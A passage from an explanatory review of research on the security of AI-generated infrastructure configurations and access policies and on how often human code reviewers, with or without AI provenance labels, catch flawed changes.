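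The rules also differ. The studies of human-written files looked for a handful of patterns known as security smells, such as a password in the file, a download without encryption, or a comment marking something that still needs fixing. Checkov has a much longer list. Definitions and samples seem to matter a lot even among studies of human-written files. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) cites earlier research for a rate of 75% of files, far above either range that Li and colleagues give. Published scripts may also have been reviewed and repaired over years, whereas the benchmarks test unedited model output.

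*Compared to What?* (2026) argues that scanner results for generated files need a baseline of human-written files run through the same tools, and it sets out to supply one. Without a baseline, if a scanner reports eight findings for each resource in a generated file, readers can't tell whether the model is careless, the model writes more infrastructure per file, or the scanner flags almost any template heavily. DPIaC-Eval could also have provided a baseline, since each of its 153 tasks comes with a working reference template from AWS's samples or a public repository, but Zhang and colleagues report no Checkov results for those templates.

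In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing people and models on the same task. Ansible roles are reusable packages of instructions for installing and configuring software. They asked 16 models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write a role that installs the web server Tomcat 10 and its Host Manager. They did not mention security in the request. They compared the results with 119 human-written Tomcat roles from Ansible Galaxy, a community repository.

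The researchers' own grading software gave each role a security score between 0 and 1, without deploying it. The average over all 135 roles was 0.634, and only one model, Perplexity's Sonar, scored higher. The published scores work out to an average of about 0.60 for the models and 0.64 for the human-written roles. It's hard to say what this small difference means for an attacker.

The faults the researchers found by hand are easier to interpret. None of the models used Ansible Vault, which encrypts passwords, and their roles contained sensitive data in plain text. Six of the 16 didn't set file permissions. But the researchers don't report inspecting the human-written roles the same way, so we can't tell from these faults whether the models or the humans did worse.

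They also asked each model whether its code followed any recognised standard. The seven models that named a relevant standard averaged a security score of 0.599, slightly below the 0.618 average of the six that claimed none. A reviewer therefore learns very little about a configuration's security from a model's claim that it follows best practice.

Even this comparison is imperfect, because the human authors wrote their roles for their own purposes rather than in response to the researchers' one-sentence request, and each model contributed only one role. It suggests that, without security instructions, models of that period wrote Tomcat roles that were somewhat worse than the average published one, but it doesn't show that human-written configurations are a safe baseline.

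Li and colleagues describe a controlled experiment on ordinary code in which 58 computer science students programmed a linked list in C, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assisted students introduced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. The difference is small, but the students chose and edited the assistant's suggestions, and a coding agent that writes a whole access policy gets less human help.

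Studies that test generated application code without comparing it to human-written code report much higher figures. Li and colleagues cite one that found about 40% of 1,689 programs from GitHub Copilot vulnerable, and Konala and colleagues cite another that found vulnerabilities in 62% of 331,000 generated C programs. Bugs in C often involve memory handling, and access policies don't handle memory, so neither figure is a useful estimate for configurations.

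### Whether asking for security helps

Firouzi and colleagues tested the simplest remedy, asking for a secure file, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They collected 341 flawed Ansible and Puppet files from GitHub, found 89 distinct insecure patterns in them, and for each pattern wrote a request likely to reproduce it. For example, a request might ask the model to protect passwords with SHA1, an outdated algorithm, without mentioning that this is unsafe.

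Both models produced a secure script for only 7% of the requests. GPT-4o produced a flawed script without warning in 75% of cases, and Gemini did so in 56%. The researchers designed the requests to mislead the models, so the results show how the models respond when an engineer asks for something unsafe, not how often they write insecure configurations in general.

Adding the word "secure" to the request raised the share of secure scripts to 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini. (The paper also gives a maximum of 19% in one place.) It had a larger effect on warnings. Flawed scripts without a warning fell to 44% for GPT-4o and 34% for Gemini, mostly because the models added warnings to scripts that were still flawed. Those warnings don't help if an agent passes the file straight to a deployment tool without an engineer reading them.

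Li and colleagues measured such warnings. They had GPT-4 turn their flawed scripts into written instructions, then asked eight models from around 2023 to write each script again from those instructions and report any security weaknesses. GPT-4 did best, identifying 57.5% of the weaknesses, and 52.5% of its warnings were correct. Its F1 score, which combines those two measures, was 0.549 out of 1. The researchers then trained CodeLlama, an open model, on thousands of scripts with comments marking the weaknesses, and its F1 score rose from 0.276 to 0.771. But these scores only measure whether a model points out a flaw, so a model could score well and still write a password into the script.

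More specific instructions can have a much larger effect. In the second part of their study, Konala and colleagues included security rules from the Center for Internet Security (CIS) in the prompt. CIS publishes checklists, called benchmarks, for configuring common software safely. The Tomcat prompt covered 21 rules, such as disabling the port that can shut the server down, and the prompt for the MongoDB database covered seven. The researchers then deployed the roles in isolated test environments and ran CIS's assessment tool on the running software.

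Only four of the 16 models wrote roles that had correct syntax and met the requirements in the prompt well enough to count as successes:

| Author of the role | Tomcat rules met | MongoDB rules met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 95.2% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Pixtral Large | 47.1% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1% | 85.7% |
| Best human-written role | 23.8% | 42.9% |

Konala and colleagues describe the best model's result as a fourfold improvement over humans, which is misleading as a comparison of ability. The models received the rules that the assessment tool would check, while nobody had asked the human authors to follow them. An engineer given the same rules might do far better than 23.8%. The table also leaves out the 12 models that failed. There are only seven MongoDB rules, so each one changes the score by 14 percentage points.

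A company that already has a written checklist can get a capable model to follow most of it. Claude Opus 4 missed only one of the 21 Tomcat rules. It is unclear how much the rules improved the roles, because the researchers didn't run the CIS tool on the roles that the same models had written without the rules. They did find that all four models used Ansible Vault and set file permissions once they had the rules.

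Long instructions can also make models perform worse. When Li and colleagues added definitions of nine weaknesses to their prompt, the models built specifically for code struggled to give a valid answer.

Another concern with prompts like Konala and colleagues' is that, if the prompt and the test contain the same list, a good score may show only that the model can follow that list. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, avoided this problem in a study of application code. He built a tool that uses a description of the task to select relevant security requirements from a general manual, and the tool was given no information about the tests. He also wrote the manual, so he had an interest in the outcome, but other researchers made both benchmarks he used.

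On the first benchmark, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 59 short Python programs with and without the requirements. The share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44.1% without them to 78.0% with them. On the second, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 web applications, which the benchmark tested with real exploits. Among the applications that worked, the share that withstood every exploit rose from 65% to 86%, though with so few applications this difference could be due to chance.

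Farinha argues that many poor scores occur because the instructions don't say that the task requires a secure version, even though the model can write one. The large gain on the Python tasks supports this argument, since the model didn't change.

Alongside this gain, the share of Python programs that passed all the functional tests fell from 42.4% to 33.9%. The share that were both fully working and fully secure rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, but that increase was not statistically significant, and the equivalent count for the web applications only rose from 17 to 18 out of 28. Some of the programs that no longer passed were arguably better than the tests. For example, one application required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used the password `pass1` to register a user. Others had real bugs, including a validator that rejected every valid input.

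For configurations, this suggests that a prompt should state what the particular job needs. "Follow the principle of least privilege" does not specify which permissions the backup job uses. Given "The job only lists and reads files in the invoice bucket", a capable model will probably produce a policy with the right two actions. An independent check needs the same statement, so once the engineer has written it, comparing the finished policy with it takes little extra work.

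### Whether newer models do better

Newer models don't consistently write more secure configurations in these studies. In DPIaC-Eval, 10.4% of Claude 3.7's templates passed every applicable Checkov rule, compared with 6.7% for the older Claude 3.5. But in Konala and colleagues' test with CIS rules, Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, produced incomplete code with syntax errors. Sonnet 4 had the highest score of the 16 models on SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming ability, so skill at programming doesn't guarantee good configurations. Sonnet 4's result may also be due to chance, since the test used only one role per model for each piece of software.

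One also cannot infer a trend by comparing results from different years. Claude Opus 4 scored 23.1% on Checkov, about twice the 11.5% of the best model in DPIaC-Eval, but the 11.5% leaves out templates to which no Checkov rule applied. With those counted as passes, the best model in DPIaC-Eval scored 24.2%. Vargas and colleagues also used different tasks and gave Claude Opus 4 detailed security instructions and five attempts. A fair test would run successive models on the same tasks with the same prompt and scanner. Most of the models with published configuration scores date from 2025 or earlier, so a company that uses a newer one has to estimate $p$ from its own files.

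## How much review catches in human-written changes

"Trust after review" protects a company only if reviewers stop most of the flawed changes they read. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports that OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance for developers, considers secure code review probably the most effective way to find security bugs early. This only compares review with other methods, so review could still miss most flaws.

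Project records show that reviewers find security problems. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) studied 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL and the programming language PHP, and found comments raising security concerns in 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) found 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests in ten open-source projects, or about one in 650. Neither count gives a catch rate, because nobody knows how many flawed changes the reviewers approved, as OpenSSL's reviewers did with Heartbleed.

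To measure a catch rate, researchers give people a change with known flaws and count how many they report.

### Flaws that look wrong and flaws that don't

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' vacations, without telling them that the study was about security. Of the reviewers, 105 had at least three years of professional programming experience.

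Eighty of them received code that pasted an employee number directly into a database query, so an attacker could enter query language instead and change what the query did. This flaw, called SQL injection, is one of the best known in programming. The other 66 received code that let employees buy vacation days without checking that the number was positive, so an employee who bought minus five days would receive money instead of paying it.

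Of the 80 reviewers, 52 (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) noticed the unchecked number. Both flaws come from trusting user input, and both are easy to fix. Braz and colleagues argue that SQL injection is easier to notice because textbooks teach the pattern, while reviewers have to think of the negative number themselves.

They then told everyone who had missed the flaw that there was a vulnerability in the code, but not what kind. On a second look, 13 more people found the SQL injection and 7 more found the unchecked number. The other 60 still missed the flaw.

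The same difference may affect review of the backup policy. Many reviewers have learned to look for the asterisk in `s3:*`, but they may miss `s3:DeleteObject` when a policy lists it by name.

The code also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 of the 146 people found. Those 76 were not significantly more likely than the others to find the vulnerability. So a report of a real bug is little evidence that the reviewer also checked the change for security.

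### Asking for a security review

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers find more flaws when asked to look for them in a second experiment, *Less is More*. They gave 150 people 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws: it wrote sensitive user data to a log file when a database operation failed, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

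| What the reviewers received | Found the log leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| An instruction to focus on security | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The instruction and a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The instruction and a seven-item checklist tailored to the change | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

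The instruction made a large difference, but the checklists added nothing significant, even when tailored to the flaws in the code. Braz and colleagues write that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Reviewers without the instruction found 8 flaws and missed 58. Those who received it, including the two checklist groups, found 127 and missed 107. The odds rose from 8/58 to 127/107, a factor of about 8.6, while the catch rate rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about 4.5.

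Some reviewers without the instruction said they had been looking at other things, such as the code's structure and readability. One who missed the MD5 flaw assumed somebody else would do a separate security assessment. The only one who noticed the log leak worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs.

A company can easily add such an instruction to every pull request. But each participant did only one review, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts once reviewers have seen the same instruction hundreds of times.

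People miss many vulnerabilities even in a dedicated security review. Braz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 30 hired developers searched for vulnerabilities in a small web application that had seven known ones. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a higher catch rate may come with more wrongly rejected changes.

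### Ordinary bugs and risk scores

Reviewers also miss many faults unrelated to security. For *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), di Biase and colleagues asked 28 developers and students to review about 100 lines of changes to a simple arcade game, with three planted faults. The participants had first practised by adding three features to the game themselves. Together they made 37 of 84 possible detections (44%), and only one person found the third fault.

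Half of the participants received the change as two smaller pull requests, one for each purpose. They raised one false alarm, compared with six in the other group, but didn't find more of the faults than that group did. Smaller changes may spare authors unnecessary corrections without making the approved code safer.

Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, used real bugs from Apache Commons Lang, an open-source Java library. Each of their 48 participants reviewed three changes, which contained two or three known bugs in total. For 26 of the participants, a prototype tool called Gherald displayed risk scores for the change's author and for the files and methods it touched. The author's score is

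$$\text{author risk} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}(E + A + F),$$

where $E$ is the author's experience in the project, $A$ is recent activity and $F$ is familiarity with the files, each on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the project's other authors. Someone with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 gets a risk of 0.2, and a newcomer gets a risk close to 1. The scores for files and methods rise with the number of recent bugs in them. Gherald doesn't point to any particular mistake.

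Participants with the scores found 30% of the known bugs on average, while those without them found 12%. Thirteen of the 26 people with scores found at least one bug, as did 5 of the 22 without. The difference was statistically significant, but the effect was small, and the study had fewer than half of the 106 participants it was calculated to need. Everyone in the first group saw all the scores, so the experiment can't show which ones helped.

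The 12% probably understates how well reviewers catch bugs in general. The library's developers had merged these bugs and only fixed them later, so the sample contains only bugs that had already escaped detection once.

### How real reviews differ

In some ways, review was harder in both of Braz and colleagues' experiments than it normally is. Participants read unfamiliar code, couldn't question its author, and had little at stake beyond a five-dollar donation to charity. A reviewer who maintains the backup system knows more about a change to it and has more reason to care.

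In other ways, the experiments made review easier. The changes were short and the participants were volunteers. The researchers also excluded people who had skipped or skimmed the task, whereas a company can't exclude reviewers who skim. The catch rates therefore don't transfer directly to any particular team, but they do show that competent people often approve serious flaws, and that the catch rate depends heavily on the kind of flaw and what the reviewer is looking for.

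Three reviewers who each caught 54% of flaws would together catch about 90% if their misses were independent. In practice they would catch fewer, because some flaws are hard for nearly everyone to find. If each reviewer had a 1 in 28 chance of finding a fault, as with the third fault in the arcade game, ten reviewers would all miss it about 70% of the time.

### Configurations and access policies

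None of these experiments asked people to review a configuration. The closest work is on access review, in which staff check people's access rights within an organisation. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people who do this work and found that its difficulties include scale, technical complexity, human error and exceptional cases. They concluded that a reviewer has to know about the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the policy. Much of this isn't in the policy itself.

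They also designed AuthzMap, an interface that gives reviewers more of this context, and compared it with two existing interfaces. *Improving Access Review with AuthzMap*, a page from their laboratory, LERSSE, reports that it made access review more efficient in most scenarios. This is evidence that context helps, but it doesn't show what share of errors reviewers catch.

Configurations may be harder to review than code because the effect of a line often depends on other files. Suppose a pull request changes one line of the company's Terraform files:

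```
backup_buckets = ["company-invoices", "company-payroll"]
```

A reviewer sees a sensible-looking line that adds the payroll bucket to the list of buckets a nightly job backs up. If a policy in another file grants the job `s3:*` on every bucket in that list, the new line also lets the job delete the payroll records. The pull request doesn't show that policy because nobody changed it.

A change's effect can also depend on the live environment. AWS combines the permissions from all the policies attached to a role, so a backup job with a correct policy can still delete invoices if another policy allows it. If an engineer attached that other policy by hand in the web console, it won't appear in any file in the repository.

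One participant in *Less is More* missed the MD5 flaw because they expected that the algorithm "could be configured in another part of the software". Reviewers of configurations have even more reason to assume this, because settings in other files often do change the result, and reviewers can check those settings only if they know where to look.

An access policy, however, can be much shorter than the code in these experiments. A reviewer who knows what the backup job does can check two permitted actions against it in a minute. The Java results therefore don't show whether catch rates for configurations are higher or lower overall, but they give no reason to assume that reviewers catch nearly everything.

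### Benefits besides caught flaws

Companies also review changes for reasons that catch rates don't measure. Yu and colleagues note that review helps new staff learn, spreads understanding of the system's design and improves the quality of the code. If a colleague has reviewed the backup policy, at least two people know what the job is allowed to do, which is useful if it fails while its author is on holiday.

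Reviewers also suggest improvements to code that already works. Di Biase and colleagues asked participants to report only functional problems, but the participants volunteered 26 other suggestions, including ways to make the code easier to read and maintain.

Talking through a change can reveal problems that reading it silently doesn't. Braz and colleagues cite interviews with twelve industry experts, which found that many of the most effective ways to find security problems involve one person questioning another. For example, an author who has to explain why the backup job needs `s3:*` may realise that narrower permissions would do.

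Review also creates accountability, since two people put their names to the change. An author who expects a colleague to read her policy may check it more carefully before submitting it. This would lower $p$ without raising the catch rate. The experiments couldn't detect such an effect because the participants had no influence over the flaws in the code they received.

An automatic check provides few of these benefits. A company that replaces human review with automatic checks might stop more excess permissions but end up with engineers who don't understand their own systems. This is a good reason to keep people reading changes, but it doesn't make an approval stronger evidence that a particular policy is safe.

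### How much of the trust comes from the author

Review catches only some of the flaws in human-written changes, so much of a company's trust in an approved change has to come from its author. The following example uses two catch rates from *Less is More*, 12% and 54%, and the other numbers are invented. Suppose that reviewers wrongly reject 10% of good changes. A careful author's changes are flawed 2% of the time, and reviewers catch 12% of the flawed ones. An average author's changes are flawed 10% of the time, and reviewers catch 54% of the flawed ones. By the approval formula, even with the better review, about 5% of the average author's approved changes are flawed, compared with about 2% of the careful author's.

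A company that extends "trust after review" to a coding agent still reviews the changes, but it can't assume that the agent is as reliable as a careful human author.

Companies may also know less about their human authors than they think. The colleague's record of thirty-nine sound policies out of forty shows she is reliable only if someone would have noticed the unsound ones. Excess permissions cause no errors and reviewers often miss flaws, so some of the thirty-nine may grant too much access. To check, a company would have to compare her old policies with the access each job needs.

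## Experiments on people judging AI-generated code

Someone reviewing a change written by a coding agent may see a provenance label instead of a colleague's name. Researchers have tested whether such a label affects what people accept, and whether people who ask an AI system for code can tell if the result is safe.

### Complexity and labels

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh et al., 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 385 participants each reviewed a set of code changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision. On platforms such as GitHub, such a revision answers a reviewer's comment with replacement lines that others can accept with a single action.

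Suppose a reviewer comments that `s3:*` in the backup policy is too broad. The coding agent proposes replacing it with `s3:ListBucket`, `s3:GetObject` and `s3:DeleteObject`, a change that takes one click to accept. The proposal responds to the comment by narrowing the permissions, but it still lets the job delete invoices.

Singh and colleagues varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI system. They also accounted for whether the revision was correct. They expected complex code to strain reviewers' attention and make them less certain, leading them to rely on rules of thumb and the suggestion they were shown.

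The researchers counted how often people accepted an incorrect revision (over-acceptance) and how often they rejected a correct one. In the approval formula, the first rate corresponds to $1-d$, where $d$ is the catch rate, and the second corresponds to $f$.

Reviewers accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. There was no statistically supported evidence that the label affected their decisions or changed the effect of complexity. The complexity result shows the direction of the effect, but a company can't use it as a value for its own $d$, which depends on its reviewers and code.

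### What the missing label effect leaves open

An experiment can fail to find an effect because there isn't one or because it had too few participants to detect it. The range of effects the data can't rule out matters more than the fact that a result was not significant.

A rough calculation shows how wide that range can be with 385 people. Suppose each participant makes one decision, about 192 see each label, and half of each group accept the revision. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is then

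$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{192} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{192}} \approx 0.10,$$

or 10 percentage points in either direction. If only half of the participants see an incorrect revision, the margin for over-acceptance grows to about 14 points. These are invented conditions, not the study's own intervals, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a label effect of five points.

A five-point effect wouldn't matter much to most companies. When generated changes have $p = 0.3$, $d = 0.5$ and $f = 0.1$, about 19% of approved changes are flawed. If a label raised the catch rate by ten points, to 0.6, that share would fall to 16%. Lowering it to 6% would take a catch rate of 0.87, and an experiment with 385 people would probably detect an improvement that large. Singh and colleagues' result doesn't prove that labels do nothing, but it is fairly good evidence that a label alone won't make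 up for a much higher flaw rate.

The experiment is less informative about whether labels matter more for complex code. Answering that requires comparing the label's effect on simple code with its effect on complex code, and each of the four groups has only about 96 people. Under the same assumptions, the margin of error doubles to about 20 points, so Singh and colleagues treat any differences they observed here as preliminary.

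Another possible reason for the missing effect is that some participants suspected an AI system wrote the "human" revision too, since many developers now expect colleagues to use AI tools. The two groups would then have held similar beliefs about the code despite seeing different labels.

### Automation bias and overload

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence for it warrants. A driver shows this bias when she sees a "road closed" sign but follows her navigation system past it. If she misses the sign because the junction is busy, the cause is overload, not automation bias, because she would also have missed it when using a paper map.

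A reviewer might approve the backup policy because she assumes that the agent knows the AWS permission system better than she does, or because she has eleven other pull requests to read before lunch. Rahman and colleagues also warn that reviewers who rely too little on automation may reject useful changes despite sufficient evidence.

An experiment that varies both complexity and labels can separate these explanations. The table uses invented numbers to show the share of reviewers who would accept an incorrect revision under each explanation.

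| Explanation | Simple code, human label | Simple code, AI label | Complex code, human label | Complex code, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload only | 30% | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| Automation bias only | 30% | 45% | 30% | 45% |
| Overload, plus automation bias when the code is complex | 30% | 30% | 45% | 60% |

Singh and colleagues' results look most like the first row, although their experiment can't rule out a weak automation bias.

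The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If reviewers are overloaded, a company can give them fewer or simpler changes. Splitting a change in two may not be enough, since di Biase and colleagues found that it didn't help reviewers find more faults. If reviewers defer to machines, a provenance label could do harm by showing them when to defer. An independent check on permissions works in either case, because its result doesn't depend on how tired or trusting the reviewer is.

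### Telling people that an AI system wrote the code

A smaller experiment did find a benefit from disclosure. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) recruited 28 people from a university community, mostly students, including 12 who had just finished an introductory Java course. The researchers told half the participants that GitHub Copilot had written the code they were about to work on, and told the other half nothing about its source.

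All participants received the same three Java projects: a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a program for managing a zoo. Copilot had written parts of each from prompts that the researchers designed to produce mistakes, and the resulting code contained 12 known bugs. In the zoo program, for example, Copilot's code gave lions feathers instead of fur. Participants had 20 minutes per project to find and fix the bugs. They could run the code and use Copilot themselves, but they couldn't browse the internet.

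Participants who knew the source repaired 57.7% of the bugs on average, compared with 44.6% for the others, or about seven bugs instead of five. They did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. The p-value was 0.042, so a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if disclosure had no effect. That value implies a 95% interval for the difference from just above zero to about 26 percentage points, so the benefit could be large or negligible. The researchers also compared the groups on many measures, which makes any single result just under the 5% threshold less convincing.

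The informed participants also seemed to search more. They used features for tracing code, such as jumping to where a function is defined, 4.6 times per task, compared with 2.8 in the other group. Their eyes also spent more time moving between points on the screen, a sign of searching. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.078 and 0.076), so the evidence for more searching is weaker than the evidence for better repairs.

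Disclosure increased participants' effort and the time they spent looking at the text. Informed participants rated their effort at 6.4 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 5.6 for uninformed participants. They looked at the text for an average of 254 seconds per task, compared with 207. A reviewer with three hours a week for reviews may not be able to keep up that extra attention.

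It's unclear why the informed group did better. Tang and colleagues suggest that these participants concentrated on the prompts, which appeared as comments in the code. But the informed group had the higher ratio of time on code to time on comments, which, if anything, suggests the opposite. They also used Copilot nearly twice as often, though neither difference was significant at the 5% level. Some of their advantage may have come from asking Copilot for a new version, which doesn't help a reviewer who only has to approve or reject the code.

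Tang and colleagues' experiment doesn't necessarily contradict Singh and colleagues'. A label that improved people's judgement by five points would be compatible with Tang and colleagues' result, and Singh and colleagues' experiment could have been too small to detect it. The tasks also differed. Tang and colleagues' participants knew they had to repair something and had time to run it, so they could act on their suspicion. Someone who has to accept or reject a proposed revision may be just as suspicious but have no specific way to act on it.

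Jarmak similarly argues that the label in Tang and colleagues' experiment prompted people to verify the code but was not a form of verification. He advises teams to compare equivalent reviews with and without disclosure, using their own tools and under their own time pressure. He also warns that a label which disappears when a change is merged leaves an incomplete history that looks complete.

Companies that want reviewers to know that an AI system wrote a change probably have to tell them. Of the 14 participants who received no information, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised a language model wrote the code, even though it included feathered lions.

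### Accepting fewer machine-labelled changes

Before language models wrote much code, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, tested whether people treat the same code change differently when they think a machine made it. The 37 participants were computer science students at the University of Michigan, 26 of them undergraduates. Each lay in a brain scanner fitted with an eye tracker. For each pull request, they saw a profile of the supposed author for five seconds, then had 25 seconds to review the change and decide whether to accept it.

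The 60 pull requests came from real C and C++ projects. The researchers labeled each one as the work of a man, a woman or a machine, and varied the label between participants. This separates the effect of the label from the quality of the code.

Participants were less likely to accept pull requests with the machine label and more likely to accept those with a woman's name and face ($p < 0.05$). Rahman and colleagues call the association with the machine label small. Participants acknowledged a bias against machines but not a gender bias, although they treated the women's pull requests differently and spent less time on them. Reviewers may therefore not notice how much an author's identity affects their decisions.

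The "machine" in this experiment was an automated program repair tool, a type of software that proposes bug fixes and predates today's coding agents. People may judge a modern agent very differently. Even for repair tools, the direction of the bias varies between studies. Huang and colleagues cite work by Ryan and colleagues in which inexperienced programmers trusted automated repairs more than human ones, while experts were less accepting of them.

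A label can lower acceptance without improving judgement. Suppose a company receives 1,000 changes, of which 100 are flawed ($p = 0.1$), and reviewers reject half of the flawed changes ($d = 0.5$) and 10% of the sound ones ($f = 0.1$). They approve 860, of which 50, or about 6%, are flawed. Suppose they then reject 40 more because of a label, which lowers the acceptance rate from 86% to 82%. If all 40 are flawed, only 10 of the 820 approved changes are flawed, or about 1%. If all 40 are sound, the flawed share stays at about 6%, and 40 authors have to redo sound work.

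Huang and colleagues' result shows that a label can make people more reluctant to accept a change, but not that it helps them find flaws. With 25 seconds per pull request, a suspicious participant had little time to look for a reason to reject it. To find out whether a label helps people find flaws, researchers have to know which changes are flawed and count how often people accept flawed changes separately from how often they reject sound ones, as Singh and colleagues did.

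Neither Tang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues followed people over weeks of ordinary work. If most of a company's changes eventually carry an AI label, reviewers may stop noticing it. Those who still notice it will no longer be able to use it to decide which changes deserve more attention.

### The person who asks for the code

An engineer who asks a coding agent for an access policy decides whether to submit what the agent writes, so she is the policy's first reviewer, even if she doesn't think of herself as one.

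*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known experiment on people in this position. Some participants had an AI assistant for security-related programming tasks, and others worked without one. Rahman and colleagues report that the experiment had 47 participants, and *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes five tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Participants with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

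For a company that relies on review, the misplaced confidence may be the more serious problem. Suppose an agent generates 1,000 changes, 300 of them flawed, and the colleagues who review them catch half of the flawed changes they receive. If the engineers submitting the changes first find and fix half of the flaws, reviewers receive 150 flawed changes and miss 75. If the engineers feel confident and submit everything unchanged, reviewers receive 300 flawed changes and miss 150. Reviewers can't easily tell which situation they are in, because a pull request doesn't show how carefully the submitter read it. They may even take the submitter's confidence as a sign that she checked the policy.

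The linked-list experiment with 58 students found a smaller difference in security, with the assisted group introducing only slightly more security bugs. The other experiment used security-related tasks, which gave participants more opportunities to make a security mistake than a linked list did.

The assistants have also changed. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites a 2023 replication of an earlier test that examined assistants' suggestions without human users. In the replication, the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. People may write more secure code with better assistants, but these don't necessarily fix misplaced confidence, because users may trust an assistant more as it improves and check less for its remaining mistakes.

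Some generated mistakes are hard to notice by reading. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* recounts that a security researcher, Lanyado, found assistants inventing software package names. An attacker could register a package under an invented name and use it to distribute malicious code to developers who follow the assistant's advice. An engineer can read the install line and find nothing wrong, because the name is plausible and the package exists, so she has to check who published it. The same applies to a generated Terraform file that downloads a module from a public registry.

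### How long people look at suggestions

*An Eye for AI* (Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz, 2026) used eye tracking to measure how much attention programmers give to AI code suggestions. The study recorded 35 professional and student developers while they programmed with a tool like GitHub Copilot. The developers didn't look at about half of the suggestions. They looked at the others for an average of about 0.9 seconds each and used less than a quarter of them.

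These figures don't show that people accept code without reading it. A suggestion in an editor stays out of the file unless the programmer accepts it, so ignoring one is safe. The average of 0.9 seconds also includes the many suggestions people rejected, and they may have looked longer at the ones they kept.

A coding agent reverses this default by writing the backup policy into a file, where it stays unless someone removes it. An engineer who ignores part of the agent's work may end up with an asterisk in the policy, which wouldn't happen if they ignored an editor's suggestion. A company therefore can't use *An Eye for AI* to judge how carefully engineers read agents' changes.

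Alakmeh and colleagues found that each suggestion briefly interrupted the developer's work. If these interruptions add to mental fatigue, they could contribute to overload even among people who don't particularly trust AI.

### Labels and plausible code

The experiments by Singh, Tang and Huang and their colleagues are about labels. In each, the researchers varied what people believed about the source of the code while keeping the code comparable. They tell a company what disclosure might change. They can't establish whether flaws in AI-generated code are harder to find than flaws in human-written code, because none of the three compared people's ability to find the two. (Experiments such as *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) instead study reviewers who receive automated review comments.)

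Perry and colleagues' confidence result bears more directly on plausibility, since participants trusted code that was less secure. The code's appearance may explain that trust, but participants may also have relied on the assistant's reputation or thought less about the problem because they weren't writing every line.

Tang and colleagues' interviews give some support to the idea that generated code looks trustworthy. Eleven of the 28 participants praised its style and readability, and some considered it better than human-written code in these respects. One said that Copilot "writes better variable names or method names". Others found Copilot's mistakes ridiculous, and several complained about repetitive code or an answer that Copilot had copied from the example in the instructions.

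To test whether tidiness makes reviewers miss more flaws, researchers would have to plant the same flaw in tidy and sloppy versions of the same change, and hide the author of both. If reviewers found the flaw less often in the tidy version, this would support the concern that fluent text hides mistakes. The concern would then apply to tidy human-written code as well, and an "AI-generated" label would be a poor guide to which changes need careful reading.

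### From program code to access policies

None of these experiments tested security configurations. Rahman and colleagues compare their survey with eight earlier studies, including those by Singh, Tang, Huang and Perry and their colleagues, none of which covers configurations either. Some of the findings probably apply to access policies better than others do.

Complexity may matter less for the backup policy, which is short, than for a large Terraform project in which the effect of one line depends on several files. A reviewer who has to follow a variable through four files to find out which buckets a job can reach faces much the same difficulty as someone reviewing complex code. But nobody has measured whether over-acceptance rises as much for Terraform projects as it does for complex code.

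The benefit Tang and colleagues found from disclosure may be harder to reproduce for security configurations. Their participants often tested a program by running it and looking at the output, and used a debugger much less. Running a program can show that a calculator is broken, but it doesn't reveal excess permissions. An engineer made suspicious by a label could run the backup job ten times and become more confident in a policy that still allows it to delete invoices.

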